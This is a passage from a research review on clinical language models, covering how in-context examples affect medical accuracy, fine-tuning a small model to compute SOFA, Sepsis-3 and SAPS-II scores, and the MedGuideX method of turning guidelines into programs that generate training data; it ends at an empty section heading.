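In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested the parts of Medprompt on this model. With no examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 Turbo using the full Medprompt method. Adding five examples to the prompt significantly reduced o1-preview's accuracy. On the other exams, the examples generally had a neutral or negative effect, while voting helped on every one.

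MedQA contains some mislabelled and ambiguous questions, so a model that scores 96% may have had almost no room to improve. That could explain why adding examples didn't help, but not why it made the results worse. The researchers suggest that several similar questions in the prompt may have confused the model. o1-preview probably didn't get its high scores by memorising exam questions, because it also got 98.2% on a Japanese licensing exam that dates from after its training data ended.

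*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows the harm more clearly. It tested five open reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion weights. Each model was given the most similar solved problems from a large collection, and the solutions included detailed reasoning from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. On a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%.

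The models often treated the new problem as if it were the example. In one case, the example ruled out choosing two neighbouring items, while the new problem ruled out choosing a chair together with both of its neighbours. The model applied the example's restriction to the new problem. A model could make the same mistake with a guideline by carrying over a threshold from a stored patient whose other details resemble the new patient's.

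Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model compare the example with the new question, identify which methods carry over, and then solve the question without the example in view. Compared with using no examples, this raised GPT-4.1 from 34% to 48% on the mathematics competition and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, by 2.7 points. For the kidney rule, the comparison step could identify that the stored patient's eGFR is 58 and the new patient's is 24. None of these experiments tested the method on guidelines.

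There may be a second reason why reasoning and examples combine poorly. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) proposes that a long chain of reasoning weakens the examples' influence by separating them from the final answer. When the researchers inserted meaningless text between the examples and the answer, accuracy generally fell as the distance grew. The tests used artificial pattern-finding tasks, so this is at best a partial explanation for medical questions.

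Strong models may also not need examples, even if they have no special training in reasoning. On the mathematics problems in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), higher-quality worked solutions brought little or no gain over the question alone in most settings, although they worked better than the standard solutions and sometimes helped Qwen2.5-72B.

### Ninety-five models on clinical text

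BRIDGE suggests that examples are worth including for clinical records, although the results on exams and mathematics might suggest leaving them out. Its tasks include finding symptoms in notes, classifying patients and summarising records, in nine languages. Wu and colleagues gave each model either no examples or the same five randomly chosen examples for each dataset, and averaged its scores across all tasks.

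With examples, 91 of the 95 models improved, 64 of them by more than a fifth of their original score. Some of the changes were large:

| Model | No examples | Five examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 14.2 | 33.1 | +18.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 55.5 | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 52.6 | +8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.2 | 51.4 | +7.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 25.3 | 23.1 | −2.2 |
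| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 29.0 | 25.1 | −3.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (reasoning) | 21.3 | 15.5 | −5.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B (reasoning) | 19.8 | 13.0 | −6.8 |

The four models that lost points are all fairly small reasoning models. Larger reasoning models still gained, but less than other models. The Qwen3 family allows a close comparison because it has 11 pairs of similar models, one that reasons first and one that answers directly. The reasoning model gained less in every pair, with an average gain of 6.2 points compared with 10.8 for the direct model. At eight billion weights, the reasoning model scored 40.0 without examples and the direct model 33.9, but with examples they scored 45.2 and 45.5.

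Examples probably helped so much here because the tasks have conventions that a model can't predict. Datasets may differ on whether a suspected disease counts as a diagnosis, and each requires a particular output format. Examples helped most with tasks such as extracting medical terms and events. BRIDGE also scores badly formatted answers as empty or replaces them with a random label, so a model could gain many points just by copying the format of the examples. This may account for much of the improvement in older medical models, which often failed to produce valid answers.

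Fine-tuning can teach the same conventions. Vithanage, Deng and colleagues, in *Evaluating approaches of training a generative large language model for multi-label classification*, had Llama 3.1 8B label nursing notes from Australian care homes for signs of agitation, depression, frailty and malnutrition risk. Examples helped the original model, but the fine-tuned model did equally well without them.

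With a stronger model and good instructions, the benefit of similar examples can nearly disappear. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 could tell if reports of clinical trials contained the details that reporting checklists require. Adding a similar example raised the F1 score, which balances missed details against false findings, from 0.822 to 0.830. Giving GPT-5 the right sentences from the report, chosen by experts, raised it to 0.893, a gain about nine times as large. The checklists cover how to write up trials, not how to treat patients, but the task resembles applying a guideline because the model must compare a text with a stated requirement.

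### How similar cases can miss the branch that matters

Suppose the kidney rule has four branches, depending on kidney function and on whether the patient takes a blood thinner:

| | No blood thinner | Blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR 30 or above | Drug A | Drug A, half dose |
| eGFR below 30 | Drug B | Drug C |

The new patient is a 71-year-old woman with diabetes and swollen ankles. Her eGFR is 24 and she takes a blood thinner, so she should get drug C. The hospital's store contains these cases, with invented but realistic similarity scores:

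| Stored patient | eGFR | Blood thinner | Answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 70, diabetes, swollen ankles | 58 | Yes | Drug A, half dose | 0.95 |
| Woman of 73, diabetes, swollen ankles | 64 | No | Drug A | 0.93 |
| Woman of 69, diabetes, high blood pressure | 27 | No | Drug B | 0.90 |
| Man of 45, inherited kidney disease | 22 | Yes | Drug C | 0.71 |

An embedding reflects the whole description, in which age, sex and diabetes take up more space than one laboratory value. The three most similar cases therefore come from the three wrong branches, and drug C never appears in the prompt. A model could reasonably infer from these cases that patients with poor kidney function should get drug B and that patients on a blood thinner should get half the dose. It would then recommend half-dose drug B, which the guideline does not recommend for any patient.

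Random selection has the same weakness when a branch is rare. If 3% of a large store belongs to the drug C branch, the chance that five random examples include at least one such case is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14

so the prompt would lack it about six times out of seven. Choosing one case from each branch guarantees that drug C appears. It still leaves the exact threshold unclear.

Contrasting pairs solve this by changing one fact at a time. The developer could describe the same woman four times, with an eGFR of 29 or 30 and with or without a blood thinner. These four examples cover every branch and show where the threshold lies. But if the threshold later moves to 45, the developer will need a new set at 44 and 45.

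### Which selection rules have support

The evidence for these methods is uneven, and most of it comes from tasks other than guideline adherence.

| Selection rule | Evidence | Main risk for guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Same examples for every question | Tested on exams and clinical text | Cover only a few rules |
| Random | Tested on exams and clinical text | Miss rare branches |
| Most similar | Tested, with mixed results | Miss the branch that applies |
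| One per branch | Plausible | Leave thresholds unclear |
| Contrasting pairs | Plausible in prompts | Need rewriting after a revision |

Fixed examples take little work, but a handful can't represent a large set of guidelines. Shen and colleagues, for instance, used the same three guideline examples for every test question and reached an average accuracy of 54.1%.

Similar examples do not reliably beat random ones. They added 1.1 points in Medprompt, while in the GPT-5 test the differences between selection methods were minor. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of prompt engineering for knowledge graph question answering*, GPT-3.5 did 4% worse with similar examples than with random ones. In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven open models identify where in the brain epileptic seizures began from descriptions of the seizures. Six of the seven scored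 higher with similar examples and a shuffled list of brain regions than with voting alone. The improvement passed both of the study's statistical checks for only one model, and near-duplicates among the stored cases can inflate such gains.

Some systems try to vary the examples by sorting stored texts into clusters, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025) does. Of the tested methods, this is the closest to choosing one case per branch, but the clusters come from embeddings, which would probably group the women with diabetes together whatever their kidney function. The cancer-staging experiment indirectly supports using contrasting pairs, because fine-tuning worked best on groups of similar patients with different answers. However, a model may learn less from a few such cases in a prompt than from training on them.

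Both of the plausible rules also require the developer to know the guideline's branches. A guideline rule with eight yes-or-no tests can have up to 2⁸ = 256 branches, too many to give an example of each, but a few lines of text may be enough to state the rule. Once the developer has identified it, it makes sense to put its text in the prompt before trying examples. In one case from *MedGUIDE*, a model overlooked that a patient's lung tumours had disappeared after treatment and chose the wrong next step. With the decision tree in the prompt and no solved cases, it chose correctly. If a model still misreads a threshold or skips an exception when it has the text, it is reasonable to try a contrasting pair of examples aimed at that mistake.

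## Intensive-care scores: a small fine-tuned model against larger prompted ones

Fine-tuning can use thousands of solved cases, while a prompt has room for only a few, too few to show patients on both sides of every threshold. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, tested how much fine-tuning helps with three sets of intensive-care rules (SOFA, Sepsis-3 and SAPS-II). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on written calculations for real patients and compared it with models of up to 70 billion parameters that had the rules and one solved case in the prompt.

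The fine-tuned model applied the rules almost without error, while the prompted models made many mistakes. All the models did badly when they also had to predict the patient's condition a day ahead. The rules measure how ill a patient is and don't recommend a treatment, so the experiment tests only whether models can apply thresholds to a patient's data, which is one part of following a guideline.

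### Working out the scores

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems, based on the worst values in 24 hours. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means worse organ function.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Under Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the SOFA total rises by at least two points:

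sepsis = suspected infection and (SOFA on day two − SOFA on day one ≥ 2)

One of the training cases is a 75-year-old man with a suspected infection:

| Organ system | Measurement | Day one | Points | Day two | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | Glasgow Coma Scale | 11 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 55 | 1 | 65 | 1 |
| Lungs | Oxygen ratio | 200 | 2 | 200 | 2 |
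| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per µl) | 310 | 0 | 310 | 0 |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dl) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Kidneys | Urine (ml per day) | 1,095 | 0 | 150 | 4 |
| Total | | | 5 | | 9 |

The Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness from 3 to 15, and a rating of 10 to 12 gives 2 points. A mean arterial pressure below 70 gives 1 point, so the improvement from 55 to 65 doesn't change the points. The oxygen ratio is the oxygen pressure in the man's blood, 100, divided by the share of oxygen in the air he breathes, 0.5. A ratio below 300 gives 2 points, and a ratio below 200 gives 3 if the patient is on a ventilator.

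Only the patient's kidneys get worse. Less than 500 ml of urine a day gives 3 points, and less than 200 ml gives 4. Creatinine, a waste product in the blood, also counts towards the kidney score, but his stays at a harmless 0.4. His total rises by four points, twice the increase Sepsis-3 requires, so he counts as septic.

The Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS-II) estimates the probability that a patient will die in hospital. It adds up points for 12 measurements, age, type of admission and certain chronic diseases, then converts the total S into a probability:

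logit = −7.7631 + 0.0737 S + 0.9971 ln(S + 1)

P(death) = e^logit / (1 + e^logit)

In the researchers' example, a 70-year-old woman gets 15 points for age, 5 for low blood pressure, 6 for her oxygen ratio and 11 for passing only 140 ml of urine. Her total of 37 gives a logit of −1.409 and a probability of 19.6%. The example leaves out admission type and chronic disease, so it may understate her risk.

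### From patient records to training text

The patients come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Staniek and colleagues used 44,858 stays and divided them by patient, so nobody appears in both the training and test data. They then sampled 15,000 two-day windows for training and 3,000 for testing.

Each training text starts with a long list of the first day's measurements and their times. For Sepsis-3, it also states whether doctors suspect an infection. The solved calculation comes next. Ordinary code computes the scores, and a template turns them into sentences, for example that the lowest platelet count is 310 and the clotting score is therefore 0. The researchers wrote the template for SOFA and Sepsis-3 by hand. Anthropic's Claude wrote the SAPS-II template, guided by the first one and the published definitions.

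Unlike the training material in the hepatitis C experiment, these texts don't include the rules, so the model has to infer from the cases that the clotting score changes at platelet counts of 150, 100, 50 and 20. The researchers used LoRA with a rank of 16, and a training run took 60 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor.

The prompted models included the original 8B Llama, the 70B version and Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese reasoning model from April 2026. Each received the scoring rules, one complete solved case and the new patient's measurements.

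### Two ways to mark a calculation

Derivation correctness measures how often a step follows from the previous one under the rules, even if the previous one was wrong. Value correctness measures how often a number matches the one calculated from the patient's real measurements.

Suppose the model misreads the man's coma rating as 14 and gives him 1 point. The derivation is correct, because 14 does earn 1 point, but the value is wrong, because his true rating of 11 earns 2. If the model reads 11 and gives 1 point, both the derivation and the value are wrong.

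A program marks each answer by searching it for keywords, extracting the numbers and accepting a deviation of up to 5%. A SOFA total below 20 must therefore match exactly. Staniek and colleagues point out that a correct written derivation doesn't prove the model reached its answer that way.

### Applying the rules to the current day

These are the derivation scores for some of the steps:

| Step | 8B, prompted | 70B, prompted | Qwen3.6-27B, prompted | 8B, fine-tuned |
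|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA: nervous system points | 69.3% | 80.3% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| SOFA: circulation points | 51.6% | 69.6% | 82.2% | 99.8% |
| SAPS-II: heart rate points | 32.2% | 54.8% | 84.5% | 100.0% |
| SAPS-II: age points | 13.8% | 20.0% | 17.1% | 100.0% |
| SAPS-II: total | 53.2% | 32.2% | 22.2% | 100.0% |
| SAPS-II: logit | 6.5% | 8.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% |
| SAPS-II: probability | 30.1% | 85.9% | 94.7% | 100.0% |

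The age scores are suspiciously low for such a simple lookup, probably because of an error in the prompt. Its list of age points gives 16 for ages 70 to 74 and has no entry for 75 to 79, but the solved case in the same prompt gives a 70-year-old 15 points, and the fine-tuning data also uses 15. The list seems to be off by one row, so a prompted model that followed it would often be marked wrong.

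This mistake does not affect the score for the SAPS-II total, which depends only on whether the total follows from the points the model wrote down. Oddly, though, the larger models did worse at what is essentially adding 13 numbers. On SOFA, which has six numbers to add, the 70B model got the total right 89% of the time and the 8B model 54%. The required format may be part of the reason, because it puts the total straight after the last item, with no room for intermediate sums. The logit is harder still because it involves a logarithm, which most people would need a calculator for.

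The value scores indicate that much of the prompted models' difficulty with SOFA came from doing arithmetic over a long list rather than not knowing the thresholds. The 70B model found the highest creatinine value, which it could read directly from the list, for 97% of patients. It got the lowest mean arterial pressure, which it had to calculate from pairs of readings, right for only 22%, and the total urine output, which it had to add up over a day, for 26%. Fine-tuning brought the 8B model to between 97% and 100% on all three.

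### Predicting the next day

To warn of sepsis early, a model has to estimate tomorrow's measurements before it can apply the rules to them. The researchers compared the predictions with what happened to the patients. They also tested the fine-tuned model connected to a separate forecasting model trained on the same kind of records.

| Result | 8B, prompted | 70B, prompted | 8B, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with forecaster |
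|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA total correct, day one | 11.1% | 23.6% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| SOFA total correct, day two | 11.7% | 17.6% | 20.3% | 24.3% |
| Septic patients identified | 33.2% | 11.8% | 26.3% | 38.6% |
| Sepsis-3 F1 | 0.231 | 0.108 | 0.254 | 0.309 |

The fine-tuned model's accuracy on the SOFA total fell from 97.9% to 20.3% on day two, close to that of the prompted models. It still applied the scoring rules almost perfectly, but to values it had often predicted wrongly. For instance, it predicted creatinine correctly for 40% of patients and urine output for 13%.

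For sepsis predictions, the formula for the F1 score is:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

About 220 of the 3,000 test cases were septic. Judging by its published rates, the fine-tuned model caught about 58, missed 162 and raised 178 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of 116 / (116 + 178 + 162) ≈ 0.254. The prompted 8B model caught about 73 but raised roughly 345 false alarms. The difference in F1 is only just significant (p = 0.048). A hospital that cares most about not missing sepsis might even prefer the prompted model, though neither is good enough to rely on.

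The written derivation doesn't seem to be holding the predictions back. Staniek and colleagues trained a similar network to predict sepsis directly, without calculating SOFA, and its F1 was 0.277. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.332 using summaries of the measurements, slightly better than any of the language models. This supports the researchers' view that forecasting is the main difficulty. The derivation's benefit is therefore a calculation doctors can check, rather than a better prediction.

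### Learning exceptions

Standard SOFA rules can be misleading for patients with chronic diseases. A man with long-standing kidney failure may have a high kidney score every day, whether or not he has an infection. Doctors have no agreed list of adjustments for such patients, so the researchers tested whether a model could learn them from examples.

One set of exceptions came from the medical literature. Stage 3, 4 or 5 chronic kidney disease sets the kidney score to 2, 3 or 4 respectively, and dialysis or any other treatment that replaces kidney function sets it to 4. Leukaemia or lymphoma sets the clotting score to 4. Moderate to severe liver disease sets the liver score to 2, and dementia sets the nervous system score to 2.

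These exceptions can reverse a diagnosis. The researchers give a second version of the 75-year-old man, who has the same measurements but also has lymphoma and liver disease and is on kidney replacement therapy. On day one, his clotting score becomes 4, his liver score 2 and his kidney score 4, so his total is 15 instead of 5. His urine output falls on day two, but his kidney score is already at the maximum, so his total stays at 15 and he doesn't count as septic, as he did in the first version. Exceptions can prevent false alarms like this, but they can also hide a real decline.

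With these exceptions in force, the fine-tuned model calculated the day-one total correctly for 97.9% of patients, compared with 40.7% for Qwen3.6-27B and 14.5% for the 70B Llama. But the published prompt doesn't appear to list the exceptions, so the prompted models had to infer them from one solved case. The patient in that case had severe kidney disease and lymphoma and was on kidney replacement therapy. He produced no urine, so his kidney score would have been 4 even without the exceptions. They visibly change only his clotting score, from 3 to 4.

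That case doesn't show a model how to handle dementia or liver disease. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn exceptions from thousands of training examples, but it doesn't show that a prompted model would fail if it were given the list of exceptions.

The other set was synthetic. The researchers randomly gave most patients a diagnosis code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and each code changed the score of one organ. The paper's first version describes leaving that organ out of the total, while the revised version describes raising its score to 4. The model was trained on 11 codes, and one test set also included five that were not in its training data, which appeared in about 900 of the set's 3,000 cases. In the first version's results, the exceptions changed the total in over 40% of cases, and the model derived the total with 100% accuracy, as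 it did with familiar codes.

This shows that the model did more than memorise complete codes, but the unseen codes closely resemble the familiar ones. For example, the model trained on I50.0 and I50.9, two codes for heart failure, and the test added I50.1. The first letter alone identifies the organ for every code in the experiment: I for the heart, J for the lungs, K for the liver, N for the kidneys and D for clotting. A model could score 100% by learning only that pattern, and it might then miss diabetic kidney disease, whose code begins with E. Staniek and colleagues acknowledge that they tested new codes within a scheme they had constructed, not new kinds of exception.

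### Why not use a calculator?

An ordinary program can apply SOFA and Sepsis-3 without error. *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb* describes open-source code that does this for a Dutch intensive-care database. Staniek and colleagues also needed such a program to write their training texts.

They reply that they don't aim to replace a calculator. They have in mind a hospital where doctors correct the model's output for local patients, and where nobody has written down exactly which conditions should change which score. A calculator can't apply unwritten rules, but a model might learn them from the corrections.

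That is a reasonable use for fine-tuning, but the experiment only simulates it. Every exception is a fixed rule that a programmer could add to a calculator with a few lines of code. Real corrections would be far fewer than 15,000, and doctors would sometimes contradict one another. The researchers had no such corrections, and they didn't test how many the model would need.

Language models are also useful when the measurements have to be found in a doctor's notes, but even then the model can extract them and leave the arithmetic to code. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) tested something close to this on a benchmark of 55 medical calculators, where the model has to read a patient description and work out the result. GLM-4.7, an open model, had no fine-tuning, but its score on a sample of 275 questions rose from 36% to 85.5% when it was given the calculator's rules in the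 prompt and could run code.

Developers can also have a language model write the calculator. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), a model turns each scoring rule into a Python function, and the system checks the function on eight solved cases before using it on patients. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) instead has the model write a new program for each patient. With this method, the model could attempt all 55 calculators in the same benchmark, while a library of ready-made calculators covered only 22.

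The most serious flaw in the comparison by Staniek and colleagues is therefore that the prompted models could not run code. They did worst on averages, sums and logarithms, which code handles perfectly. With a code tool, they would probably have come much closer to the fine-tuned model on the standard scores, though they would still have needed to know the exceptions.

### How fair was the comparison?

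The prompted models were also given only one solved case as an example, which the researchers attribute to limits on prompt length. Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000 tokens, so the limit may have come from one of the other models or from the available hardware. More examples would probably have helped, as they did in the BRIDGE tests, partly by showing the models the expected format.

Format affects the results here too, because the marking program searches for particular phrases, and these appeared in every text used to train the fine-tuned model. Two other models, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, did not follow the template at all, so the researchers couldn't score their intermediate steps. HuatuoGPT also made errors unrelated to format. In one answer, it described a rise from 4 to 6 as a one-point increase, then counted a suspected infection as enough for sepsis anyway.

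To partly separate format from ability, the researchers gave each model the correct text up to a given measurement and let it continue from there. The 70B model's derivation score for the lungs on day two rose from 31% to 83%, which suggests that many of its original errors came from the format or from earlier steps. But its score for the change between the two days fell from 89% to 48%. Without the correct text, the model had probably often predicted no change, which makes the subtraction trivial. The fine-tuned model stayed above 99% on every step of this test, so its advantage isn't only due to format.

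The lack of a retrieval system made no difference to the rules available for the standard scores, because the prompt already contained them. Retrieval could still have supplied the missing exceptions or worked examples from similar patients.

Staniek and colleagues left out the large commercial models because, they write, the data provider's privacy policy prohibits the comparison. The policy, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), is slightly less strict. It forbids sharing the records with third parties and strongly recommends local models, but it allows cloud services under certain conditions, including that the provider doesn't keep the data, train on it or allow human review of it. Researchers who can't verify those conditions have to use local models, as this team did, but they could still choose larger open ones. The results therefore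 show that a fine-tuned 8B model can beat prompted models of up to 70B on this task, but not how it compares with the strongest models of 2026.

SOFA dates from 1996 and kept its thresholds for nearly 30 years, which makes it well suited to fine-tuning. In 2025, *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* introduced new thresholds and took account of newer organ-support treatments. To move the fine-tuned model to SOFA-2, a hospital would have to change the program that writes the training texts, regenerate them and repeat the 60-hour training run, but nobody would have to correct 15,000 cases by hand. The same advantage applies when developers generate training data from executable rules for many guidelines.

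## Turning guidelines into programs that generate training data: MedGuideX

Staniek and colleagues used a program to score intensive-care patients and turned the results into thousands of training texts. Shen and colleagues do something similar for 841 guidelines, using a language model to work out the logic of each rule. They call the model trained on this data MedGuideX. Their study, released in May 2026 and since revised, also tests retrieval, in-context examples and other kinds of fine-tuning on the same base model. The base model is Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model, which they use in versions with four and nine billion weights.

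MedGuideX had the best average score in that comparison, but the four main tests mostly measure diagnosis. A smaller test on held-out guidelines comes closer to measuring adherence. Training also improved results on that test, although the trained model still chose the wrong action in almost a third of cases.

### From guideline text to a program

The researchers started from an open collection of 37,970 guideline documents used to train the medical model Meditron. They kept only American documents, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the PubMed literature database, and removed incomplete documents and older duplicates. GPT-5.4 then extracted the recommendations, wrote a decision tree for each, and checked the trees. Ordinary code converted the trees that passed this check into Python programs.

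| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Guidelines | 841 |
| Candidate recommendations | 4,750 |
| Usable recommendations | 3,796 |
| Decision trees that passed the check | 2,800 |
| Working programs | 2,793 |

Most of the discarded candidates did not name both a concrete action and the conditions for it. The pipeline also took at most eight recommendations from each document, so it covered only a small part of a long guideline.

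One source document is about kidney infections in children. In it, Chishti, Maul and colleagues (2010), in *A guideline for the inpatient care of children with pyelonephritis*, recommend how to collect urine before giving antibiotics. Toilet-trained children should provide a "clean catch" sample, taken midway through urination, and doctors should use a catheter for patients who can't do this reliably. As a decision tree, the rule looks like this:

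```
Is the child toilet-trained?
├─ No  → use a catheter
└─ Yes → Can the child reliably give a clean-catch sample?
         ├─ Yes → collect a clean-catch sample
         └─ No  → use a catheter
```

The MedGuideX program for this rule is wrong because it can recommend both methods at once for a child who can't give a clean catch. Shen and colleagues found the mistake in a targeted check, and correcting it would change an answer in four of the six counterfactual questions generated from the rule. They also re-ran the programs on all the training questions and reproduced every stored answer. But that only shows the programs are consistent, because a program with a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time. They don't estimate how many of the other 2,792 programs misstate their guideline.

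Some of the source guidelines are also old. The diabetes diagnosis rule that Shen and colleagues use to illustrate their method comes from a 2010 statement about exercise and type 2 diabetes, which the American College of Sports Medicine has since updated, according to MDedge's *Sports experts on T2D*. The rule may still be valid, but the pipeline removed an old guideline only if the collection held a newer one with the same disease, patient group and other labels. A hospital outside the United States may also have its own guidelines that give different advice.

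### Factual and counterfactual questions

For a factual question, the pipeline picks values for a patient's age, test results and other facts, runs the program on them and stores the action it returns. GPT-5.4 then writes an explanation that follows the branches the program took. The researchers made sure the questions covered every condition in a tree and that answers recommending no action did not dominate. This produced 4,963 questions.

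The training prompt includes the program as well as the patient description, so the model is trained to apply a rule it is given, whereas Staniek and colleagues' model had to infer the thresholds from solved cases. This training suits a system that also retrieves guideline text.

Counterfactual questions ask how the advice would change if one fact about the patient were different, and they leave out another fact that the model has to work out. For example, under the four-branch kidney rule from the discussion of examples, patients with an eGFR below 30 get drug C if they take a blood thinner and drug B if they don't. All other patients get drug A, at half the dose if they take a blood thinner.

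Suppose a woman has an eGFR of 24 and the guideline recommends drug C. The question doesn't mention whether she takes a blood thinner, and it asks what the guideline would recommend if her eGFR were 58. The model should solve it in three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the missing fact. With an eGFR of 24, only a patient on a blood thinner gets drug C, so she must take one.
2. **Intervention:** change her eGFR from 24 to 58 and leave the blood thinner as it is.
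3. **Prediction:** apply the rule again. She should get drug A at half dose.

The missing fact can't always be worked out from the case. Among 4,623 counterfactual questions with a missing yes-or-no fact, Shen and colleagues found 1,123 in which both "yes" and "no" fit the information given. Both led to the same final answer, so that answer was sound. But the training explanation states one of the two as if it followed from the case, which could teach a model to assert things about a patient that the information given doesn't establish.

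When the missing fact is a number, even the final answer can be uncertain. One program, for overcrowded intensive-care units, calls for action when the number of patients reaches three times the unit's usual capacity. A unit with 30 patients that needs no action could have a usual capacity of 12 or 13. If the number of patients rises to 36, the unit needs action only if its usual capacity is 12. The researchers don't know how many questions have this problem, and they did not retrain the model without them.

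### Supervised training, then rewards

In the first stage, the model learned to reproduce the explanations and answers for an equal mix of factual and counterfactual questions. The researchers used LoRA with a rank of 16, and training the larger model took about 16 hours on eight GPUs.

The second stage used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each factual question, the model wrote 24 answers, and a program checked whether each one gave the action that the guideline program had returned. In its simplest form, GRPO compares the reward r for each answer with the average for the group:

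Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₄) / 24

If six of the 24 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 24 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This stage took another 33 hours.

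### Four benchmarks, mostly of diagnosis

Shen and colleagues tested the models on MedQA's licensing-exam questions, on 897 published case reports (MedCaseReasoning), on 1,000 of the Boston patients with abdominal pain whom Hager and colleagues had studied (MIMIC-CDM-FI), and on 1,000 emergency department records (ER-Reason). These are the results for the model with nine billion weights:

| Method | Case reports | Exam | Abdominal pain | Emergency | Average | Change |
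|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.7% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 25.7% | 53.3% | |
| Retrieval | 31.9% | 74.7% | 82.5% | 27.4% | 54.1% | +0.8 |
| Three examples | 33.1% | 74.9% | 80.1% | 28.2% | 54.1% | +0.8 |
| CPGPrompt adaptation | 14.2% | 59.2% | 67.6% | 19.9% | 40.2% | −13.1 |
| Fine-tuning on raw guideline text | 28.9% | 65.0% | 78.4% | 21.5% | 48.5% | −4.8 |
| MedGuideX | 41.4% | 80.1% | 85.2% | 28.7% | 58.9% | +5.6 |

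The small gain from retrieval is weak evidence of whether guideline text makes a model follow guidelines, because three of the four tests require only a diagnosis and the exam consists of general medical questions. One of the case reports describes an eight-year-old boy with mouth ulcers, bloody stools and blood clots in the veins of his brain. The correct diagnosis is Behçet's disease, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, and a collection of mostly CDC guidelines probably has no passage that would settle the diagnosis.

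The retrieval system was also basic. It used only keyword search to find three chunks, then cut each to 700 characters, or just over 100 words. A chunk could be about 4,500 words long, so the cut may often have removed the relevant recommendation. The NICE system, by comparison, supplied ten complete chunks.

The same three factual questions from the training set served as examples for every test question. They showed the model how to apply a guideline rule, which is of limited use for naming a disease. With the four-billion-parameter model, though, retrieval (26.3%) and examples (26.1%) both slightly outscored MedGuideX (25.9%) on the emergency records.

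When the researchers fine-tuned the model on raw text, they trained it to continue or reproduce guideline passages, without any questions about patients. Its score fell on all four tests, probably because it became better at writing guideline prose and worse at answering questions. In the hepatitis C experiment, where fine-tuning worked well, Giuffrè and colleagues had added question-answer pairs after the guideline text.

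MedGuideX's own gain is better evidence of improved diagnosis than of adherence, and some of it may not come from the guidelines. The researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Training taught the model to reason briefly before answering, which may have helped regardless of what the training questions were about. The study doesn't include a version trained the same way on medical questions unrelated to guidelines, so the size of this effect is unknown. On the case reports, the trained model corrected 133 of the base model's wrong diagnoses but got 55 wrong that the base model had got right.

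Two physicians preferred MedGuideX's explanations to GPT-5's in most comparisons. However, the researchers had chosen the 30 cases partly because MedGuideX's explanations looked better in them, so this preference doesn't show which model's explanations are better in general.

### What the CPGPrompt result means

CPGPrompt lost 13 points in this comparison, but the version that Shen and colleagues tested was very different from the original. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a language model convert guidelines for headache, low back pain and suspected prostate cancer into decision trees, each of which people checked. GPT-4o then worked through the tree for each patient, answering questions such as "Does the patient have a thunderclap headache?", while ordinary code chose the next branch.

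In the adaptation, a keyword search found three recommendations for each test question, and Qwen3.5-9B built a new decision tree from them at test time. Nobody checked these trees, and the question was usually about a diagnosis that the recommendations didn't cover. The drop to 40.2% is a reason to avoid having a small model improvise decision trees, but it isn't evidence against using trees that people have checked.

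In its original evaluation, CPGPrompt scored at most slightly higher on referral decisions than referring every patient would have. On 323 invented patients, its F1 score for deciding whether to refer someone to a specialist or emergency department was 0.90 for headache, 1.00 for back pain and 1.00 for prostate cancer. But 98 of the 128 patients with headache needed a referral, as did all 99 with back pain and 91 of the 96 in the prostate cancer set. A program that referred everyone would have scored 0.87, 1.00 and 0.97.

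Choosing the correct action was harder, with F1 scores of 0.44 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. The prostate rules depend mostly on laboratory values, which GPT-4o could compare with a threshold. For headache, it often misread statements that a symptom was absent, and it referred about 21 of the 30 patients who didn't need a referral. A correct tree therefore still leads to wrong advice when the model misjudges the facts at a branch.

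### How much do the programs add?

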